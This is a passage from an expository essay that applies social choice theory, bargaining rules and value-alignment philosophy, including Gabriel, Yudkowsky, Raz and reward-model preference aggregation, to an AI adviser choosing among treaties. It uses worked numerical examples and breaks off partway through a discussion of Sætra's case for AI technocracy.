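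The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If the adviser weights each state's gain per person by its population, it chooses X, but if it weights the three states equally, the sums are 8, 11 and 9, so it chooses Y. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) explains that a later version of the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap places. This condition is reasonable, but someone has to add it as an ethical judgement.

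### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The total depends on the assumption that a unit is worth the same to everyone. Suppose B is much poorer than A, so that each unit of extra income benefits a person there 2.5 times as much as the table shows. The totals become 710 for X, 740 for Y and 630 for Z, so Y becomes the choice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that such comparisons between people had no meaning. Amartya Sen, another economist, instead worked out what follows from different kinds of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that a utilitarian has to compare changes, for example to say that a dam helps one person twice as much as it harms another. Maximin requires only comparing levels, to say who is worse off.

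The table shows gains, however, not levels. If people start at 10 in A, 20 in B and 30 in C, the worst-off people are in A under every treaty. They end up at 16 under X, 12 under Y and 13 under Z, so a maximin rule selects X if applied to levels and Z if applied to gains. An adviser told only to "help the worst off" would not know whether to compare levels or gains.

Better data would settle part of this, such as how much poorer B is. The rest depends on what welfare means. Welfare is hard to compare between people if it means how they feel, but fairly easy if it means access to basics such as clean water. If it means getting what one wants, the adviser would have to treat someone content with cheap food as just as well off as someone satisfied only by caviar, which seems a poor basis for dividing a river.

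### The product rule and the power to walk away

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule that needs no comparison between people. In *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), he considered two bargainers and assumed that a fair deal meets four conditions:

- No available deal would be better for both of them.
- If their situations are exactly alike, they gain equally.
- Taking away deals that they would not have chosen makes no difference.
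- Changing the units of either one's utility makes no difference.

Only the deal with the largest product of gains over no agreement meets all four. The formula extends to three states. If B's units were ten times smaller, the products would be 60, 400 and 270 instead of 6, 40 and 27, and Y would still have the largest.

Nash also let the bargainers agree on a lottery. If the river states could do so, the best choice would be a lottery with about a 90 percent chance of Y and a 10 percent chance of X, which has a product of 40.8. But the states might find it hard to explain to their citizens why they had chosen a treaty by lottery.

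The third condition is the most open to doubt, because a deal that nobody chooses can still affect what a party could reasonably have hoped for. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution, which gives both bargainers the same fraction of the most they could have got. Of the three treaties, Z comes closest to this, giving A, B and C 50, 60 and 75 percent of their best results. Y gives A only a third of its best result, and X gives B only a fifth.

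The product rule treats A as one bargainer although it has ten times as many people as C. To count people instead, the adviser could raise each state's gain to the power of its population. It is easier to compare the logarithms:

100 × ln(gain of A) + 40 × ln(gain of B) + 10 × ln(gain of C)

This comes to about 179 for X, 148 for Y and 165 for Z, so the choice moves from Y to X.

The unweighted choice also depends on what would happen without a treaty. Suppose A builds a reservoir that would give its people 1.5 units each if the talks failed, where before they would have had nothing. The treaties are as good for A as they were, but its gains over no agreement fall to 4.5, 0.5 and 1.5:

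- X: 4.5 × 1 × 1 = 4.5
- Y: 0.5 × 5 × 4 = 10
- Z: 1.5 × 3 × 3 = 13.5

The rule now chooses Z, and people in A get 3 instead of 2. The choice changes from Y to Z once A can get about 1.2 on its own, and from Z to X at about 2.6. The formula hasn't changed and still treats the states alike, but it gives A more when A needs the agreement less.

A could do even better with a threat. Suppose it lies upstream and can credibly warn that it will divert the river if the talks fail, leaving everyone in B and C 4 units worse off than they are now. B and C's gains from every treaty, measured against that outcome, are then 4 units larger. If A has no reservoir, the products are 150 for X, 144 for Y and 147 for Z, so A gets X, its favourite treaty. Nash limited his paper to cases in which neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without consent, a condition many international disputes don't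 meet.

The adviser could ignore threats and measure gains from a fixed baseline, such as each state's legal share of the water. Someone would then have to choose the baseline, and A could still refuse to sign. If A could get 2.5 on its own, it would reject Y under any formula. A could also refuse under the other rules, because a treaty needs the consent of its parties, but those rules don't make a fair result depend on what A could get without a treaty.

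### Voting and the theorems of Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Voting doesn't require measuring gains. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only method that accepts every combination of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. The General Assembly's two-thirds rule doesn't treat options alike because it favours the status quo, and the IMF's weighted voting doesn't treat members alike because some have more votes than others.

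With three options, majority preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose B's gains from X and Z were swapped, and so were C's gains from Y and Z. Then B and C would prefer Y to X, A and B would prefer X to Z, and A and C would prefer Z to Y. The winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the states first voted between X and Z and then put the winner against Y, Y would win. If they started with X and Y, Z would win, and if they started with Y and Z, X would win. An AI mediator that only set the order of votes would in effect choose the treaty.

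Arrow asked whether any other way of combining rankings could avoid this. He wanted a method that meets five conditions:

- It accepts any rankings that the voters might have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking for the group, without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- No single voter always gets their way.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.

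He proved in 1951 that no method based on rankings can guarantee all five properties in every case when there are more than two options. A particular vote can still work, as in the original river example, where a majority of states ranks the treaties consistently as Y, Z, X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes several ways to avoid the impossibility result, each of which drops one of the theorem's conditions or uses more information. Majority voting among the three states could not produce a cycle if the treaties differed only in how much water A released and each state liked treaties less the further they were from its preferred amount. Real treaties usually cover several subjects, so negotiators can't rely on this.

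Another solution is to drop the last condition, as the Borda count does. With three options, each voter gives two points to its favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Y gets 4 points, Z gets 3 and X gets 2. Now suppose A submits two more drafts that are nearly the same as Z but slightly worse for everyone. With five options, a first place is worth four points, and Z beats Y by 9 points to 8, although every state still ranks Y and Z as it did before. This weakness is more serious when a system can write a hundred drafts in a minute.

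Voters can also grade the options, and the group can compare each option's middle grade. If a gain of 5 or more is excellent, 3 or 4 is good and anything less is poor, then Y and Z are both good and X is poor. A finer scale would put Y ahead. But grades are useful only if "good" means the same to every delegation, which again requires comparing people. The total and the maximin rule also avoid Arrow's result by using comparisons that rankings leave out.

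Tolerating some inconsistency is less promising. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, Arrow's other conditions lead to an oligarchy, a group whose members get whatever they all want and can each block any change. The Security Council's permanent members can each block change, and they come close to getting whatever they all want.

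Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, each published a proof of a related theorem. Under any voting method that accepts all rankings, always picks one winner, has at least three possible winners and has no dictator, a voter can sometimes do better by lying about its preferences. Suppose the river states use the Borda count and settle ties in favour of the treaty whose smallest gain is larger. If A falsely ranks Z first, ahead of X, then Z and Y tie at 4 points and Z wins, so people in A get 3 instead of 2.

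This theorem applies to a real AI adviser because it doesn't already know everyone's true preferences and has to ask. Honesty can be safe in a choice between two options or when all the options lie on one scale. Lying successfully also requires good information about the other voters and sometimes a great deal of calculation. This difficulty has given some protection in practice, though perhaps it will give less once every delegation has an AI assistant to do the calculation.

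### States or persons

The rules disagree largely because they count different things. If all 150 million people voted for their own state's interests, A's 100 million would win every vote and choose X. If each state had one vote, B and C would win with a third of the people. Counting states protects small states from permanent defeat, but it gives a person in C ten times as much influence as a person in A.

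Counting states also makes the result depend on borders. Suppose A splits into two states of 50 million people each, and everyone's gains stay the same. The product is now 36 for X, 80 for Y and 81 for Z, so the outcome under the unweighted product rule changes from Y to Z. The total for all people does not change.

Averages can also hide differences within a state. People in A gain 3 on average under Z, but this could mean that 90 million of them gain 3.5 and 10 million, whose valley the treaty would flood, lose 1.5. If the other treaties spread their gains evenly within each state, the worst-off people do best under Y, where nobody gains less than 2. Under the maximin rule, Z is therefore the best treaty when we compare states, and Y is the best when we compare persons. An adviser given only national figures would not detect the losses in the valley.

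Governments also claim that some matters are theirs alone to decide. Sen showed in 1970 that even a small right of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example was two people and a controversial book, but the same conflict can arise between two neighbouring states over a nuclear reactor. State L would most like its neighbour P to build the reactor, would rather build it itself than have none, and least wants no reactor. P would most like no reactor, but would rather build one itself than have L build it, because it trusts only its own engineers. If each state may decide about its own territory, L building ranks above no reactor, and no reactor ranks above P building. But both states prefer P building to L building, so the ranking is circular. The adviser has to set aside either a state's control over its territory or a preference that both states share.

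### Gains that arrive later

Some gains and losses from a treaty fall on people who aren't born yet. Suppose Z also protects the river from a collapse that would otherwise come in fifty years, which is worth a further 4 units of income to each of the 150 million people living there then. With a discount rate *r*, the adviser would count this as

150 × 4 / (1 + *r*)^50

million units. At 1 percent a year the benefit is worth 365 today, so the total for Z rises from 450 to 815 and easily beats X's 650. At 3 percent it is worth only 137, so Z has 587 and X wins. The choice changes at about 2.2 percent.

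There are two main reasons to discount. The first is that people may be richer in fifty years, so an extra unit of income would do less for them. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and a unit is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, this reason alone gives a rate of about 2 percent. Z then wins narrowly, with 673. The second reason is that the benefit comes later. Adding 1 percent a year for that brings the rate to 3 percent and changes the choice to X. Economists can try to forecast growth, but no forecast can show whether a person's welfare should count for less because they will live later.

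A majority of states prefers Z to Y only if the discount rate is below about 2.8 percent, while the product rule chooses Z at any rate below about 4.6 percent. Two advisers who agree on a rate of 3 percent could therefore still disagree about the treaty if one follows the majority and the other uses the product rule.

### The voting rule inside a model's training

Developers also combine conflicting preferences when they train a model on people's ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have found since.

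The standard way of turning ratings into scores is closely related to the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average success rate against the others. In the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average success rate equals its real one. Answers with higher scores then have higher average success rates, so the scores produce the same ranking as the Borda count.

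Suppose raters compare the three river treaties and each prefers whichever is better for their own state. If a third of the raters come from each state, X wins 33 percent of its comparisons, Y wins 67 percent and Z wins 50 percent, so the model learns to favour Y. If the developer recruits raters in proportion to population, two-thirds come from A, the figures for X and Y swap, and the model learns to favour X. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors follows a hidden rule for combining preferences rather than society's preferences.

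As with the Borda count, adding near-copies of an answer can also change this method's scores, even if nobody's opinion has changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded groups, but the developer has to choose how to measure the similarity between answers. A poor measure could treat two treaties as near-copies because they differ by one word, such as "may" instead of "shall", even though that word marks a major disagreement.

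Real training also uses one formula to score all answers, so a change that improves one score can worsen another. Ge and colleagues proved that, with a simple formula, training can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. Every standard voting rule avoids this mistake, though the proof doesn't show how often training makes it.

Ratings also leave out how much people care. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but the product rule ranks the first answer higher. If each rater makes only one comparison, a developer can't tell a population that hardly cares from one split into two halves with strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to recover the difference and train for whichever rule the developer wants. *Algorithmic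 Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes another way to train for goals other than total welfare, using a model's impact instead of its internal numbers.

Cycles are a further problem, because a single list of scores can't represent them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that a cycle somewhere in the raters' preferences becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That result is for preferences in general, and cycles would be much rarer if people judged answers on a single scale, such as caution.

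One response is to train the model to give a mixture of answers. In the river cycle, a maximal lottery would give each treaty a one-third chance, since each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. Nash learning from human feedback, named after Nash's work on games rather than his bargaining rule, trains a model towards such a mixture. Gölz and colleagues measured the factor by which each method can fall short of the best achievable average welfare in the worst case. When raters reliably choose the answer they like better, this factor is at most about half as large for Nash learning as for standard training. No method can guarantee a smaller factor from one anonymous comparison per rater.

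A mixture makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same question millions of times, since the different views all appear across its answers. But the river states will sign only one treaty, so whichever state drew its worst result would be bound by it for decades.

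## Choosing values when people and cultures disagree

The river states might try to agree on a rule before they argue about treaties. A's delegation could say that every person's gain matters equally, which favours treaty X. B and C could say that states are equals, which favours Y. A mediator could propose Z on the grounds that nobody should end up with very little. These are all respectable moral positions, and even people with no stake in the river disagree about them.

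In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that AI developers should look for principles that people with different moralities could all accept as fair, rather than try to work out which moral theory is true. He thinks every major Western moral theory either has very implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even if one were correct, its supporters could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Training a model on what people already do and believe doesn't avoid the problem, because people can be wrong. Gabriel describes three ways of finding principles that people could all accept.

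### Human rights as common ground

One way to choose values when people disagree is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such a principle is human rights. One person may support them because human life is sacred, another because states owe them to their citizens, and a third because they tend to reduce suffering. He cites scholars who find support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

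An AI adviser that respected human rights would never recommend starving a besieged city, but those rights would be less help in deciding what a climate fund should pay for. Rights against being killed or tortured have wide support, but they mostly forbid actions. Rights to food and health care would be more useful to the fund, but governments agree on them less. The United States has never ratified the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has signed but not ratified the companion covenant on civil and political rights.

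Rights can also conflict. In the chlorine case, the civilians who need clean water and the civilians the army might attack can both appeal to the right to life. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle is rarely enough to settle how it applies. Razeghi cites findings that, in a substantial share of the comparisons between two answers that developers use to train models, the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer.

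Some critics make a more basic objection, that the language of human rights is itself biased. In 1947, while the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association warned against a statement based only on the values of Western Europe and America. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration the next year by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. But the UN had only 58 members then, because colonial powers still ruled most of Africa. Human rights also emphasize what individuals can claim from the state, which fits some traditions poorly. Gabriel mentions a different starting point for AI, the southern African idea of ubuntu, in which a person is a person through other people.

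Defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reply that its drafters included delegates from China, Lebanon, India and Chile, and that colonized peoples later used the language of rights against the colonial powers. This is a good answer to the claim that human rights belong to the West, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI system would apply them in a Western way, since someone still has to decide which rights come first.

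The same difficulty affects principles written for AI. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review in which Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The guidelines differed on what these words meant and whom they applied to. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were poorly represented. Gabriel concludes that it may be premature to speak of a global consensus.

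### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Gabriel next suggests asking what people would agree to if nobody could favour themselves. Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their wealth, position or moral beliefs. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they might want to keep opportunities for human control and give priority to the worst off. In the strong form of that priority, an AI system would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

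But Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose. Harsanyi thought that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average. Along the river, that person has a two-thirds chance of living in A, so the expected gain is about 4.3 under X, 2.9 under Y and 3 under Z. Rawls thought that people who couldn't estimate their chances would guard against the worst result, which means choosing Z. A person with an equal chance of representing each of the three states would choose Y, where the average gain per state is about 3.7. People behind the veil could therefore choose any of the three treaties, depending on what they know.

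When Rawls turned to international relations, he put representatives of whole peoples behind the veil of ignorance. He concluded that they would accept a duty to help struggling societies, but not a duty to keep improving the position of the world's poorest individuals. His better-known principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out, require equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He meant them for a democratic society and rejected applying them to the whole world, though some of his followers support doing so.

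The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone, because nobody has made it. A government that would lose by a principle can fairly reply that it never agreed to it. The usual answer is that the veil is meant to test reasons, not to create obligations. If A's delegation would drop its argument for X if it might turn out to be C's delegation, the argument was probably about A's interests. Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a teaching text, similarly concedes that the veil on its own leads people to ignore too much of the real world, but says it still helps correct for the bias of their own concerns.

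### What people chose in the experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether people choose different principles for an AI system when they don't know their own position. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees from separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of maximizing the group's harvest, which meant helping in the richest fields, or of helping the most disadvantaged players. About half of the participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest found out afterward. Participants were promised a larger bonus for a larger harvest, up to £1.50. Software played the other three members, though participants generally believed they were people.

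The team recruited 2,508 people for five studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written description of the game | 209 | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3. Game played in real time | 707 | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
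| 4. Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5. Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | no clear effect (p = 0.21) |

If half of the people who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 percent of those behind the veil chose this. The two large studies give the best estimate of the effect's size, since the first study's estimate is very uncertain.

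The researchers then gave each participant a new field, told them which one it was, and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a rich field and would gain by switching. Of these people, in the second study, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of the others. People who had chosen the largest total harvest and now had a poor field mostly switched, whether or not they had first chosen behind the veil. This is encouraging for anyone who wants lasting principles, although the second choice was hypothetical.

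Weidinger and colleagues think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness explained 51.2 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5 percent and political orientation at most 2.5 percent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just helped the worst off is likely to call that fair. The explanation also fits the fourth study poorly, because participants had nobody else in the group to be fair to.

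All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, so the experiments can't show whether people in Nigeria or Indonesia would choose the same principles for AI. The researchers told PsyPost that they would like to see the experiments repeated in more cultures, and that earlier veil studies had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States. Those earlier results were fairly stable between countries, but they concerned other subjects, such as the distribution of wealth. Participants in the AI experiments also had only two principles to choose from. In other experiments, Frohlich and colleagues found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total.

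The veil in these studies hid only each participant's field, whereas a diplomat would have to set aside their nationality, religion and instructions. It may be easier to hide facts from the adviser, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* proposes for people, institutions and machines. A climate fund could remove country names from applications before a model reads them, although the model might still identify an island from the description of a storm that hit it.

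### Adding up views and treating claims fairly

Gabriel's third way of finding principles, social choice, combines people's actual views instead of looking for agreement. Besides the problems Arrow identified, Gabriel worries about the views themselves. Some people want things that harm them, and others want to control how their neighbours live. People who have known only hardship may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. A system that divided aid according to what people asked for could therefore give least to those who needed it most.

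Gabriel is more hopeful about voting on principles than about continuously adding up preferences. Developers could settle technical details, while the rules that determine a system's basic goals would need public discussion and a vote. Anthropic's and OpenAI's surveys are small steps in this direction. But before a world vote, someone has to decide whether individuals or states will vote and by what rule, and the vote was meant to settle those questions. Gabriel admits that the paradoxes of voting may return here. He relies on Sen's view that no method is perfect but people can improve an imperfect one by discussing it.

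His later work with Geoff Keeling, *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025), discusses what this means for alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals and values it was meant to have. Gabriel and Keeling reject the common views that a system should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both views give too little guidance when several parties are involved and lack the right kind of justification. In their view, a system should follow principles that come from fair processes and that its developers can justify publicly.

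The difference matters for people who aren't using the system. Suppose a ministry asks a model to draft a fishing agreement, and the model saves money by letting the fleet empty a neighbour's waters. The model has done what the ministry intended, but a fair process would not have ignored the neighbour's claim. States will disagree about which processes are fair, but agreeing on a procedure can be easier than agreeing on a result. The League of Nations, for example, settled how to elect judges even though governments would have chosen different ones.

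*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on Gabriel's approach and on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two towns need the only available flood barrier and their claims are in a ratio of 60 to 40, choosing the stronger claim gives the second town nothing, while a weighted lottery gives it a 40 percent chance. The argument for a lottery is more persuasive when an AI system makes thousands of similar decisions, because if it always chose the stronger claim, a town that narrowly lost one decision would lose them all.

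But no one can hold a worldwide deliberation about every flood barrier. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Matija Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, a theory in which simple rules stand in for the agreements people would reach if they had unlimited time. They suggest that a version centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles and help a system apply them efficiently.

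### What people would want after more thought

An older proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that a superintelligent AI should look past people's present views and start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had a longer shared history and were more like their own ideals. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew.

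Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would model the mind of everyone alive and estimate how each person's wishes would change with better information, more time to think and contact with other people. It would also account for desires that people wish they didn't have. Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone partly because he thought programmers deserved no more say than anyone else, and partly so that nobody would have a reason to fight over the project.

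The AI would then act only where these predicted wishes agree strongly enough. A strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could block a weak, confused wish of 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky intended the procedure as a starting point that could be replaced in line with humanity's predicted wishes.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should leave the options open on any subject where people's wishes don't converge. If those wishes are too chaotic overall, it should call a programmer or shut down safely. He accepts that humanity might want nothing coherent. The programmers could then try a few other definitions of what people want, but must not force an answer. He also considers a "Last Judge," a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

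Yudkowsky expects a good deal of agreement because many disputes depend on factual mistakes, and because people's hatreds tend to cancel out while their goodwill adds up. This is a guess, and the little evidence there is is mixed. British groups that used the Habermas Machine moved closer together on some questions but not on Brexit, though they had far less time to reflect than he had in mind.

Yudkowsky's proposal would not guarantee protection for minorities. He concedes that 80 percent of humanity might turn out to want to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality. Gabriel's approach at least lets a minority object to a published principle, whereas nobody could check a prediction about what people would want after a thousand years of thought.

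No existing AI system could carry out this procedure, but a company or government might claim that its model knew what people really wanted. Yudkowsky gives a good reason to distrust such claims. He thinks a person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's real wishes while that person protests.

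### Acting without knowing which theory is right

People can also be unsure about their own moral views. Suppose two states share an underground reservoir. Option P lets them pump it dry within a generation, and option Q limits the pumping. According to one theory, only people alive today count, so P is worth 10 and Q is worth 8. According to another, later generations count too. Their losses would cancel the gains from P, which is therefore worth 0, while Q is worth 20. An adviser thinks the first theory has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second 40 percent. These probabilities are called credences. The expected values are:

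- P: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Q: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8

An adviser that maximizes expected value picks Q, even though P is better under the theory it thinks more likely. Choosing Q loses 2 if the first theory is right, while choosing P loses 20 if the second is. Q has the higher expected value as long as the credence in the first theory is below about 91 percent, so two delegations with credences of 60 and 85 percent in that theory could agree on Q without settling their moral disagreement.

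The comparison works here because both theories measure the same kind of benefit and disagree only about who receives it. Suppose the second theory is instead that emptying the reservoir breaks a sacred duty. Neither theory determines how many units of benefit a broken duty is worth. P wins if each unit on the second scale is worth less than 0.15 units on the first. Scholars disagree about whether a correct conversion rate exists.

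One response is to rescale every theory so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. P then gets 0.6 and Q gets 0.4, so P wins. But this assumes that the choice matters equally under both theories, which may be false. Another response is to follow the most likely theory. The result depends on how finely the adviser divides the theories. If it splits the first theory into two versions with credences of 30 percent each, the second theory becomes the most likely and the choice changes to Q.

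A moral parliament, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, replaces comparison between moral theories with bargaining. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is thought to be correct, so theories with probabilities of 60% and 40% get 60 and 40 of 100 delegates. The delegates then negotiate and vote. If the 60 delegates could win every vote, they would have no reason to compromise. Bostrom therefore has the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins.

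Suppose the parliament must also choose between R and S, which are worth 5 and 0 according to the first theory and 0 and 1 according to the second. Without a deal, the first group expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 from the reservoir decision and 0.6 × 5 = 3 from the choice between R and S, for a total of 12.2. If it accepts Q in return for R, it gets 8 + 5 = 13. The second group's expected total, on its own scale, rises from 8.4 to 20. Both groups gain from the deal without anyone converting one scale into the other.

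Someone still has to set the parliament's credences. Gabriel points out that people who use this method would have to persuade others who hold different but equally reasonable credences. A developer that gave its favourite theory 90 seats would impose its values almost as surely as if it had used no parliament. States could negotiate over the seats, but each would then have a reason to overstate its confidence in its moral views.

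### Whether future people and animals count

Every method so far depends on a list of whose interests matter. Animals and people who aren't born yet are a hard test for these methods because they can't vote, bargain or complain about the result.

Gabriel notes that an AI system aligned with present people's preferences would protect future people only as far as present people cared about them. People probably care less about generations further in the future. He thinks it is better to hold that future people have value of their own. States moved some way towards this view in 2024 by adopting a non-binding UN Declaration on Future Generations. The UN has no comparable declaration for animals. An overlapping consensus therefore offers future people some support, and animals much less.

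The veil can cover future people if it also hides which generation each person belongs to. Rawls used a version of this idea to argue that each generation should save something for the next. He did not extend it to animals, which he thought could not take part in an agreement about justice. Critics reply that the veil exists to remove the effects of luck, and being born human is also luck. If people behind the veil might turn out to be chickens, they would probably rule out the worst forms of factory farming.

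Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and let their predicted wishes decide whether to give chimpanzees a say. He thinks an infant's future should not depend only on what the infant wants now, because infants are not yet mentally developed enough to want to become adults. But this reasoning could also justify other decisions on behalf of those who can't object.

Moral uncertainty can give animals a large influence even if most people doubt that they count. Suppose a trade agreement benefits 10 million people by one unit each and makes the lives of 2 billion chickens worse by 0.1 units each. On the view that a unit matters equally whoever receives it, the chickens' loss counts as 200 million units. An adviser who gives that view only a 10 percent chance of being right would count an expected loss of 20 million units, twice the human gain, and reject the agreement. In a moral parliament,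 the same view would have 10 seats out of 100, and its delegates might only be able to bargain for larger cages.

Counting future people raises another problem, because a policy can change how many of them there are. One climate plan might lead to 10 billion people with a welfare of 5 each, and another to 6 billion with 8 each. The first has the higher total welfare (50 billion compared with 48 billion), but the second has the higher average. Gabriel cites work by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that choices like this lead to impossibility results similar to Arrow's.

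Governments can appoint someone to speak for people who can't speak for themselves, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner. An AI adviser could play a similar role for the reservoir by estimating the burden each treaty would place on people a century from now. It would still need instructions on how much weight to give those people's claims, and they could never tell it that it had misjudged their interests.

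## Whether better decisions would give a machine the right to decide

Suppose ten states fish the same stock of tuna. They meet every year to limit the total catch, and they always set the limit too high because each delegation wants more for its own fleet. An AI system has also proposed a limit each year for a decade, and the stock would clearly have done better under its proposals. The states agree that they want to keep catching as many fish as the stock can bear, and nobody has found any bias in the system. It still isn't obvious that the states should have to obey it.

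This is a question of legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, a 2024 paper, argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on what political philosophers have written about it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher sorts these philosophers into three groups. Instrumentalists judge a way of making decisions by its results, and proceduralists by other qualities, such as whether people can understand it and take part. The third group, which includes Danaher, counts both. He points out that judging by results alone could justify cruelty to a witness if it led to a more accurate verdict, while judging by procedure alone could justify a respectful process that ends in disaster.

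### Authority as a service

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that good results can justify authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority normally has a claim to obedience if people will act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by following their own judgement. He called this the service conception of authority. The ten states already have reason to preserve the tuna, so on Raz's view they should normally obey the AI system if they would preserve the tuna better that way than by following their own judgement.

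For example, suppose the only question each year is whether to cut the catch. A state's ministry answers correctly 60 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 42 percent of years, and the system will be right in about 86 percent of those disagreements. A state that always follows the system is right 90 percent of the time, but one that follows it only when the ministry agrees is right 60 percent of the time, because it always does what the ministry thought best. This helps explain why Raz wanted a directive to replace people's own judgement on the matter instead of being weighed alongside it.

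Under Raz's argument, the system has authority over a state only where obeying it helps the state make better decisions, so it might have authority over catch limits but none over fuel subsidies. A state whose scientists are right 95 percent of the time would do worse by obeying a less accurate system. It might still go along, because ten states setting different limits can't protect a shared fish stock. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. A government might reasonably include among these which language its schools teach in and whether it enters a war.

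People also need to be able to tell whether the authority is helping them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes Raz's argument to apply only where people can assess the authority's record for themselves. The states can do this fairly well for tuna, because they can count fish, but it is much harder for war. If the chance of a major war is 1 percent a year, a decade will pass without one about 90 percent of the time. If an AI adviser halved the risk, that would rise to about 95 percent. A peaceful decade would therefore be almost no evidence that the adviser had helped.

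### Sætra's defence of an AI technocracy

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies a similar idea to government. His argument for replacing the technical experts who rule in a technocracy with AI has three premises. The first is that a society should use politics to identify its fundamental values and then judge policies by them. The second is that governments should adopt the policies that do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies in certain scientific, social and economic areas.

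He assumes the last premise and says his paper is void until that premise becomes true. He sets the technical questions aside by imagining a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. It makes better policies than human experts for whatever goals people give it, but nobody can work out how it does so. He then considers five objections to using it.

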